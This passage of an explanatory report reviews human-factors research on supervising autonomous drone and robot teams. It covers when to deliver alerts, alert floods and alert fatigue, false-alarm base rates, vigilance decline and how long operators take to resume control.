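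Half of the commanders had a timeline of important events, such as lost drones and attacks on the convoy, but it did not measurably speed up their recovery. Only two of them clicked on it, and some found it distracting to look back and forth between the main screens and the separate tablet that showed the timeline. Commanders in officer training took 25 seconds longer on average with the timeline than without it. There was a hint that commanders made better decisions with the timeline, but the groups were too small to establish this.

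A team that reassigns roles in under a second could make many more changes while the operator is away for a minute than occurred in this simulation. Most of those changes would not matter to the operator, so recovery time need not increase in proportion. But it seems safer to allow an operator 15 or 20 seconds to catch up than the second or two that desk experiments suggest.

### Interruptions while watching robots

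Interruptions seem to affect people less when they only watch robots, at least in measured performance. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues had 39 people watch recorded video from either four or nine robots driving through a building. Occasionally a robot stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side, and the viewer had to select it and report the fault.

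Each person did the monitoring task for two minutes in each of three conditions. In one, nothing interrupted them. In the other two, a notification came after 15 to 40 seconds and led to a second task. In the related-task condition, they answered questions about a video of a possibly faulty robot, and in the unrelated-task condition, they retyped a message of up to 85 characters to a colleague.

The interruptions had no measurable effect on the share of faults that people reported or on how quickly they reported them. The number of robots had a much larger effect, and people with nine robots missed more faults and took longer to report them. But interruptions raised reported workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire covering factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The unrelated messages raised it more than the related task did, and with nine robots only the increase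 from the messages was statistically significant. People also found it harder to switch to the messages and to resume monitoring afterwards.

Dahiya and colleagues could have missed a cost of interruptions because of how they measured response time. If a robot developed a fault while the person was handling an interruption, they started timing only when the person returned to monitoring. For example, if a robot gets stuck 2 seconds into a message that takes 15 seconds to type, and the person reports it 5 seconds after returning, the recorded response time is 5 seconds, but the robot has been stuck for 18. This is a reasonable way to test whether people respond more slowly once they return, and the results suggest that they did not. But it doesn't measure how long robots waited for help, which is what matters for a response margin.

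This kind of monitoring also requires people to remember little. A robot driving in circles looks faulty whether or not the viewer remembers what it did a minute ago. According to the memory-for-goals model, an interruption should therefore be less disruptive here than when the operator is halfway through planning a route or comparing two drones' readings. Dahiya and colleagues also suggest that their result may be due to the task's low demand on memory. Their robots worked independently, too, so nobody had to keep track of which robot had taken over another's job.

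An interruption can also annoy people without making them perform worse. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 30 students walk to a workstation while remembering ten words. A robot that was fetching them a pen asked where they were going, which took about 5 seconds. The researchers varied the question, its timing and the distance between robot and student, and compared the results with those from a trial in which the robot asked nothing.

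Only one of 27 comparisons of memory performance showed a significant difference. In that comparison, 95.7% of the words students wrote down were correct when the robot asked a question from 5 metres away, compared with 97.9% when it asked none. With 27 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one or two such results would be likely by chance, so this is weak evidence that questions impair memory even slightly. However, students rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked a question. They also found it more distracting when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question.

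The trial without a question always came first, so some of the change in ratings may have come from students tiring of the robot. The experiment also involved one robot beside a person rather than a team on a screen. Still, both studies suggest that designers should not judge alerts by performance alone. Operators who find a system annoying may start to ignore it, which would make later alerts less effective.

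### Choosing the moment

In a 2002 experiment, Daniel McFarlane compared four ways to coordinate an interruption. For the alert about drone 6, they would work like this:

- **Immediate:** the alert takes over the screen at once, and the operator must deal with it before returning to drone 3.
- **Negotiated:** a tone announces the alert, and the operator decides when to open it.
- **Mediated:** software judges how busy the operator is and holds the alert until a better moment.
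- **Scheduled:** the system delivers its messages at fixed times, such as every two minutes.

McFarlane found that people generally did well when they could negotiate the timing of interruptions, but sometimes put them off for too long. Immediate interruptions got quick responses but led to more mistakes in the main task. A negotiated alert is therefore better suited to a battery that will last another ten minutes than to a drone that is about to collide with something.

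People who can choose when to respond to an interruption often wait for a natural stopping point. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey tested whether software should wait for one too. They interrupted people during computer tasks at subtask boundaries with low mental workload, at boundaries with high workload, and at random moments. People resumed their task sooner and were less annoyed when the interruption came at a low-workload boundary. For the drone operator, such a boundary might come after drone 3 has cleared the mast and before the next decision begins.

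Waiting until the operator finishes a single step may not be enough to prevent errors. In the UNRAVEL experiment, interruptions always came between steps, after the student had answered, and still tripled the rate of sequence errors. With the longer interruptions, the increase was smallest when the next step was U, the start of a new pass through the word. Altmann and colleagues could not explain this pattern, and students also slowed down most at that point, so they may have been more careful. But the pattern would fit the idea that an alert should wait for the end of a procedure, which in this experiment was a pass of seven steps lasting about 20 seconds.

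*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested much longer waits. Forty-two people built structures out of wooden pieces, with breaks of about six minutes, while a mobile robot occasionally came in to ask for help with its own building task. For a third of the participants, the robot interrupted at random times. For another third, a computer-vision program judged whether the person was free, and for the rest, a hidden human observer did.

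| When the robot arrived during building work | Random | Vision program | Human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before approaching | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Median time from request to start of help | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |

The observer usually held the robot back until the person had finished building. People then started helping sooner, ignored fewer requests and rated the robot as more considerate. But the total number of tasks they completed, including the robot's, was about the same in all three groups.

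The robot saved about 36 seconds beside the worktable by waiting almost three minutes at the door. Banerjee and colleagues do not count the wait at the door as lost time, because a robot could use it to look for someone else to help. A drone that has to hover until its only operator is free would lose all of that time. The experiment also had regular breaks. The operator in the quarry rehearsal was busy for most of the mission, so an alert held until a free moment could have been delayed for a long time.

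The case for delaying a non-urgent alert by a few seconds is fairly strong, because the operator can use that time to finish a step and memorise the next one. The main reason to wait is to avoid mistakes, and for that it can make sense to wait about 20 seconds for a short procedure to end. The time saved would not justify the delay, since waiting 5 seconds might help the operator resume the interrupted task less than a second sooner. These conclusions are inferred from experiments with students at desks, none of which delayed alerts about a self-organising robot team.

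The evidence for delaying a message by minutes is much weaker. Banerjee's experiment shows that such a delay can make people more willing to help, but not that they achieve more. The workload results of Dahiya and colleagues support such a delay for messages unrelated to the robots, and they suggest postponing those until near the end of the monitoring task. A colleague's question about tomorrow's shift can wait until the search is over, but a warning that drone 6 will run out of power in four minutes can't be held for three, because the operator may need 20 seconds to catch up and the drone still has to fly home.

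## What happens when there are too many alerts?

Suppose the search team's software sounds a tone for every role change, weak radio link and odd battery reading. An hour into the mission, a tone warns that drone 5 is drifting towards a power line, and the operator doesn't react.

The operator may not have got to this alert yet because a dozen arrived in the same minute. Or perhaps earlier warnings about drifting drones were wrong, so the operator no longer believes them. Or perhaps the earlier alerts were all correct, but most reported things the team had already dealt with, such as a drone taking over its neighbour's sector, so the operator has learned that alerts rarely require action.

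These causes need different remedies. Better sensors reduce false alerts, but they don't help an operator who gets 50 accurate reports of role changes. Accurate but needless alerts are probably the main danger for a team that constantly reassigns roles and usually does it well. Like false alerts, they can lead to alert fatigue, in which an operator who has seen many alerts that needed no action responds to new ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all.

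### Too many alerts at once

An operator who trusts every alert can still miss one if they arrive too fast. Refineries and power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. The usual limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard that builds on it.

According to ABB, which sells control systems, EEMUA's targets are less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another supplier, lists one or two per ten minutes as a typical target and says a plant should take action when there are more than three. Guidance from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, draws on both documents and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate drops below five.

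Real plants have often been far above these limits, as figures from the Energy Institute (2011) show:

| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

According to ABB, EEMUA 191 is based on how much information an operator can process. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* mentions an unnamed study that found operators were overloaded when they answered 20 or more alarms an hour and made more than 14 control adjustments. Twenty an hour is just over three per ten minutes, which fits Emerson's limit. The limits seem to be rules of thumb about workload rather than the exact rate at which people start to miss alarms.

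One or two alerts per ten minutes looks like a reasonable target for a robot team like the one in the quarry rehearsal, but ten after an upset looks like too many. The operator in that rehearsal was busy 78.2% of the time, which leaves about two minutes in every ten. If each alert takes 20 seconds to handle and the operator then needs 15 seconds to catch up with the rest of the team, two minutes is enough for three alerts. Ten would take almost six minutes.

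Counting alerts over ten minutes also hides short bursts. If the system sends an alert for each reassigned task, the failure of one search drone could produce six or seven alerts in quick succession without exceeding the limit of ten. One message about the whole failure would be easier to handle.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, have even more alerts. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says some organisations receive over 10,000 a day. Reviewing 10,000 alerts at one minute each would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues surveyed the problem in *Alert fatigue in security operations centres* (2025). Another survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, covers software that filters, ranks and combines alerts before an analyst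 sees them. Such software can make the workload manageable, but it can also filter out alerts about a real attack.

### Why most warnings of rare faults are false

Suppose software regularly checks each drone for a motor fault. It detects 95% of faults, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks on healthy drones. A fault is present in 0.1% of checks. In 100,000 checks, we would expect:

| | Checks | Alerts |
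|---|---|---|
| Drone has a fault | 100 | 95 |
| Drone is healthy | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9%. The software gives the right answer in 99% of checks, but there are so many healthy drones to be wrong about that false alerts greatly outnumber real ones. In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

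For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Checking more often does not help by itself. If the software checks every second instead of every minute and still raises a false alert in 1% of checks, it produces 60 times as many false alerts, while the number of faults stays the same.

One remedy is to alert the operator only after two positive checks in a row. If the checks are independent, about 90 of the 100 faults test positive twice, but only about 10 of the 99,900 healthy cases do, so about 90% of alerts are real. However, the alert comes one check later, and the software misses about 10 faults in 100 instead of 5.

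Successive checks on a robot are rarely independent, though. A gust of wind that makes a healthy motor work harder may last for several checks, and a badly calibrated sensor is wrong every time. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating at the next check, about 500 false alerts remain and only about 15% of alerts are real. A second check helps more if it uses a different source of information, such as vibration instead of motor current. The search drones similarly ask neighbours to confirm a possible victim with their own readings.

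Software can also wait to see whether a problem persists before sending an alert. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* analysed 565,413 alarms from monitors that measured the blood oxygen and pulse of newborns in a Kenyan hospital. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second wait would have prevented most of them.

However, an alarm that stops by itself may still have been useful. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records did not show whether a nurse had helped the baby in the meantime. And if a drone is 30 seconds from a power line, a 30-second delay before an alert leaves the supervisor no time to respond.

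### Crying wolf

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. An operator who checks drone 6 as soon as its battery alert sounds is complying, and one who ignores the batteries until then is relying on the system.

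One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and missed faults to reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a button if the gauge left its safe range. A quarter of the students had no help with the gauge, and the others had a voice alert of varying quality. The main part of the experiment had 80 trials, with a fault in half of them.

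| Type of alert | Faults signalled | False alarms | Average response to a signalled fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (comparable trials) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system took about four times as long to respond to a real alert as those with the perfect system. Over all trials, they were slower and less accurate than students with no alert. They probably double-checked the gauge each time. Misses did not reduce compliance, since an alert from the miss-prone system was always right.

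False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a fault, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge while the system was silent. But they did worse at the joystick task during silent periods than students with the perfect system, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues propose that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to distrust the whole system.

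False alarms look less harmful in other experiments. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and a traffic display that warned of aircraft on a collision course. One version of the display made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and a more sensitive version made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less with the more sensitive version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better with it. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that it can be worth accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses.

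The share of alerts that were real might explain part of the difference. It was 72% for the sensitive cockpit system and 56% for the false-alarm-prone gauge. Both are far above the 9% in the motor example, so we can't tell from either experiment how an operator would treat warnings that are nearly always false.

The cry-wolf effect also seems to depend on what people can see for themselves. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

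Those controllers followed the traffic closely and used the alert as a backup, but they depended on it more when a conflict was hard to visualise. The supervisor of a self-organising team has less chance to anticipate trouble, because the robots choose their own tasks and may change them at any moment. We therefore can't assume that robot supervisors are equally immune to false alerts.

### True alerts that need no action

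In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues distinguished false alarms from needless ones. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and classified each alarm as valid if it described the patient's condition correctly, and as actionable if that condition also called for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. For heart-rate alarms, 95.4% were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

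Even with perfect sensors, most of the hospital's intensive care alarms would have required no action. Removing every invalid alarm would have raised the actionable share only from 12.9% to about 17%. Similarly, a robot team could announce every role change correctly, and the operator might still have nothing to do after 49 out of 50 announcements.

The nurses responded more slowly to patients who had set off many needless alarms. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 such alarms in the past two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16.0 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, the slowest responses became much slower, but the median did not rise steadily.

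Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse may have been slow because they were busy, or because they knew from experience that the patient's alarms meant little. The last intensive care figure is also based on only 27 alarms.

Air traffic controllers get many needless alerts as well. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were correct by the system's rules but gave controllers no useful information. In 67% of the cases where controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert. Controllers did not respond to many alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error.

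An ignored alert is not always a sign of fatigue. Doctors, for example, often override the warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, they overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings about drug combinations. But in about 60% of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended.

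Some overrides are dangerous, however. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides by primary care providers with high override rates and found 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The rate at which an operator dismisses alerts does not show which dismissals were appropriate, so designers of robot alerts should also record whether each event needed a response.

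People can stay alert to the most serious warnings if these are easy to recognise. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals, where severe and less severe alarms had different sounds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. The paper's model predicts that 50 more alarms per hour would add about 10 seconds for less severe alarms and less than half a second for severe ones. Confirming an alarm is only the first step in helping a patient.

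HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a similar pattern in a later study by Bonafide's group. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. This suggests that the drone team's collision warning should have its own sound, which the software never uses for routine messages.

### Are fewer alerts always better?

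Removing less important alerts can help. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues had nine Dutch intensive care units switch, in random order, to a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. A national panel of doctors and pharmacists had chosen these combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the new system reduced the rate of high-risk combinations by 12%.

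However, only five of the nine units had used such warnings before. The other four went from no warnings to a few, so the result combines the effects of removing poor alerts and adding good ones. It is better evidence for choosing alerts carefully than for having fewer.

Removing alerts can also make no clear difference. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Eighteen wards in Melbourne either reduced their use of these alarms or tried to stop using them. Before the trial, a committee decided the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient days.

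| Compared with usual alarm use | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 days | Upper limit of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

The upper limit for the increase in falls was just below the committee's threshold on wards that used fewer alarms, but the trial could not rule out a larger increase on wards that used none. Patients on wards that stopped using the alarms reported less disturbed sleep. No group had significantly fewer falls than another, but many wards failed to keep to their assigned level of alarm use, which makes any difference harder to detect.

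In a third hospital study, people may have responded to a smaller share of alarms even though there were fewer of them. Ron, Barnett and colleagues let nurses in two Israeli intensive care units set the limits at which monitors sound an alarm, previously the doctors' job (*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, 2025). In the adult unit, observers heard about 23 alarms per half-hour session before the change and 11 afterwards. The share of monitor alarms that got any response fell from 64% to 45%.

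That result is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives the adult unit's response rate as unchanged at 50%. The study also had no comparison group, and a year and a half passed between the two observation periods. In the children's unit, the response rate rose from 65% to 69%, which could easily be chance. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that people automatically respond better when there are fewer alarms.

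Training may also matter. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who used a simple reminder of good alarm practice responded about 15–23% faster.

For a robot team, the number of alerts is a poor target by itself. A designer could halve the number by raising the threshold for motor warnings, but the operator would miss more faults. Dropping alerts for role changes that the team has already handled might reduce the number just as much without hiding anything the operator needs to act on.

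However, even needless alerts can carry useful information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that plants may have to cut their alarms by a factor of ten to meet EEMUA's recommendations. They struggle to do so while preserving situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the drone team, the map and the periodic summary can show role changes in place of alerts, as long as the operator keeps looking at them.

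## What happens when the operator is left undisturbed for too long?

Software can alert the operator only to faults it can detect. If drone 7's camera lens fogs up, the drone may keep sweeping its sectors and marking them as searched. Only a person looking at the pictures will notice that they are too foggy to show a victim, and an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may have stopped looking.

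Researchers distinguish several problems. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during a long watch. The operator keeps checking the pictures but becomes less likely to notice the fog. Complacency is relying too much on automation that has nearly always worked. A complacent operator doesn't open drone 7's pictures at all, and this can happen in the first minute of a shift if last week's missions all went well. Loss of situation awareness can affect even an operator who sees the fog. They have lost track of which sectors drone 7 took over from its neighbours, so they don't know what to search again.

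Any of these can lead to poor out-of-the-loop performance, meaning that a person responds slowly or badly when they have to step in after a long period of automatic operation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

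### Watching for rare events

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For about two hours, people in his test watched a hand move around a dial in steps and had to report the rare double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour, and that the same happened when people listened for sounds.

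A lower detection rate can mean that people find it harder to tell a double step from a single one. It can also mean that they still see the difference but want to be surer before they report it. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the two rates describe the person's reports rather than the software's alerts. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here are some made-up figures for an operator who checks pictures for fog:

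| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Later, if looking away a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 |

In the last row, the operator sees and judges as well as before but reports nothing while looking away. Someone who saw only the figures would think the operator had become both more cautious and less sensitive.

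Experiments in the 1960s gave conflicting results about what changes during a long watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity, partly because people may stop paying attention for a while. Bigger symbols on the map would help an operator with low sensitivity but would do little for one who is looking at a phone.

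Researchers also disagree about how far the decline occurs outside the laboratory, as Wohleber and colleagues (2019) describe. Hancock blames it on typical laboratory displays, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Warm and colleagues expect it in real work too, because automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is, and they found a decline in a study of drone operation.

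A recent experiment suggests that people can also lose engagement within a minute or two. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a significant change to the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading or flaps, and the person had to judge whether the change was correct. People responded more slowly after longer waits. However, a change was correct if it went in the same direction as the one before, so they had to remember the previous change while they waited. Some of the delay may have come from fading memory rather than disengagement.

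### Four hours with four vehicles

In clock-watching, people do nothing but watch. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied a more realistic job in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. People supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles divided up the work themselves, and the system prompted the operator for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

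*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty people each supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. People sat in groups of three, but each person had a separate mission. They could talk, eat, read or use the internet. Hart classified their behaviour from video. On average, they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, and ignored the mission for 44%. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

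People spent 11.4% of the time working with the system, although the required tasks took less than 2%. They also reviewed plans without being asked and created extra searches. Prompting them more or less often made no measurable difference to the total time they spent working with the system.

People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well because the automatic planner tracked best with little interference. A bored operator may therefore intervene when the robots would perform better without it.

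In four hours, five people destroyed neither of the two available hostile targets, while more than a third destroyed both. The best performer gave the mission full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up scored almost as well despite spending much of a two-hour stretch arguing about politics. During the argument, he turned back to the mission about once every 86 seconds. The woman he was arguing with looked at her laptop during the same pauses, and she was not among the top performers.

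How often operators look back seems to matter more than how long they are distracted in total. But one successful debater is weak evidence for a rule, and he may have been unusually good at switching. Cummings and colleagues also report that people generally reacted faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, even as their attention declined. Practice might explain the faster reactions, which suggest that boredom is more likely to stop operators from noticing things unaided than from answering a clear signal.

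### Taking over after the automation fails

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to work out what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions in a specialised field, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much situation awareness fell depended largely on how much control people had while the system was working. They think the most likely cause of the fall was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

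Research on automated cars offers far more data on takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

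The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so some drivers probably took about half a minute. They may have been able to act sooner but seen no reason to hurry. Drivers were generally faster when the situation was urgent, and their times varied more in conditions with longer averages. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. The second takeover was a second faster than the first.

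These averages do not show the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also stress that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

Drivers can react before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes getting ready to drive from consciously controlling the car. Putting one's hands on the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time regardless of the situation. Conscious control begins with a deliberate action, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal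 more than 10% of the way.

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds between a request to take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. That is more than twice the average takeover time, but one study in the review found that drivers given 7 seconds still had low situation awareness. Liang and colleagues compared the time that various researchers recommend with the time their drivers needed to take over. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds, and the researchers recommended allowing about 6 seconds more. Much longer warnings can also cause trouble, because a driver who sees no problem ahead may mistake the request for a false alarm.

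A driver has one vehicle to manage, faces the road, and has usually practised steering and braking for years. The search team's operator first has to find the drone that needs help, whose role may have changed a second ago, while the other seven keep moving. The commanders in Scott's drone experiment took 13 to 20 seconds to act after only a minute away, which is probably a better guide than 2.72 seconds. However, a drone that can hover safely gives its operator more time than a car at motorway speed gives its driver.

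### When the team grows or shrinks

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the number of drones, such as when several drop out, affect an operator. In two online experiments, a total of 34 participants watched 7-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

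When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people rated their workload at least as high as when its size had stayed the same. For example, ten drones could feel more demanding after a clip with twelve than after another clip with ten. After small increases, ratings were the same or lower. Small changes had little effect on how often people named the right colour.

The effect on workload was weaker for decreases of four drones and disappeared for changes of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh. But large increases reduced accuracy, and several participants described them as stressful.

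The effect could partly come from how people use rating scales. Someone who has just rated the workload of twelve drones a 5 may be reluctant to drop straight to a 3 for ten. The clips were also very short, so the experiment does not show how long workload stays raised in a real mission. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an operator is free just because drones have failed one after another.

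Supervising very few robots may be dull. In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used a button to keep between one and 15 moving robots inside an arena. With only one robot, time seemed to pass more slowly than with any larger number, and people generally felt less absorbed in the task. More robots made the task feel harder. These trials lasted at most five minutes, so they are weak evidence about boredom over a whole shift.

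### Prompts that only ask for attention

Using falsely urgent alerts to keep an operator awake would add to the needless alerts from which people learn to respond slowly. Reminders to pay attention have also worked poorly. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference to the decline.

The runner-up's habit of looking back at the mission inspired an experiment with reminders. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, the students wore headphones that played chimes to remind them to look back at the screen, at a rate that rose and fell over time.

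Scores were slightly lower with the chimes, but the difference was not significant. Some students were confused to hear a reminder to pay attention while they were already working with the system. The students were also far more attentive than Hart's participants and ignored the mission only 12% of the time, so most hardly needed a reminder.

The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, who paid more attention when they sounded more often. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was his first. Reminders might work better if the system sent them only to people who had stopped looking, though this experiment did not test that.

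### Check-ins and summaries

A scheduled check-in gives the operator a question to answer. For example, the search team's software could ask the operator every few minutes to look at one picture from each drone and confirm that it is clear. This would reveal the fogged lens, which a chime would not.

The nearest evidence is an early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which people watched for double steps on a Mackworth clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. When they were not interrupted, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the lights more slowly as time went on. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. However, interrupting someone watching a clock differs from asking an operator about a robot team, and each check-in would have the same drawbacks as any other interruption.

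Alerting the operator on a fixed schedule may reduce these effects. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, such as when requests came at regular intervals. That result comes from five or fewer studies.

The evidence for periodic summaries is weaker. The timeline of events in Scott's experiment did not measurably speed up recovery. But Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline, so a summary might help more if it includes the results of the operator's own decisions, such as that the sector they asked a drone to search again is now clear. It may be best to attach a short summary to each check-in, since the operator has to look at the screen then anyway.

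### Useful work and shorter watches

Other work can keep an operator alert. In Mackworth's experiments, even a telephone call during the watch could reduce the decline. Hart's runner-up did well while arguing about politics, which he could stop at any moment. Writing a report or checking equipment for the next flight might also help, provided the task is easy to interrupt.

Working on the mission itself keeps the operator informed. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest leaving people some real control, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation for the same reason. The search team's operator could choose which area to search next while the drones decide among themselves who covers each sector. Approving every role change would also keep the operator busy, but it would slow the team down.

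A rest may be the most dependable remedy for people who must watch continuously. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break reduced or eliminated the decline. In another early study, people's reactions slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and recovered more after a longer break than after a shorter one. Two operators could therefore take turns every half hour. The incoming operator would need time to learn what the team was doing, however, and these experiments did not include this handover or establish how long a whole shift should be.

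### Is there a maximum quiet interval?

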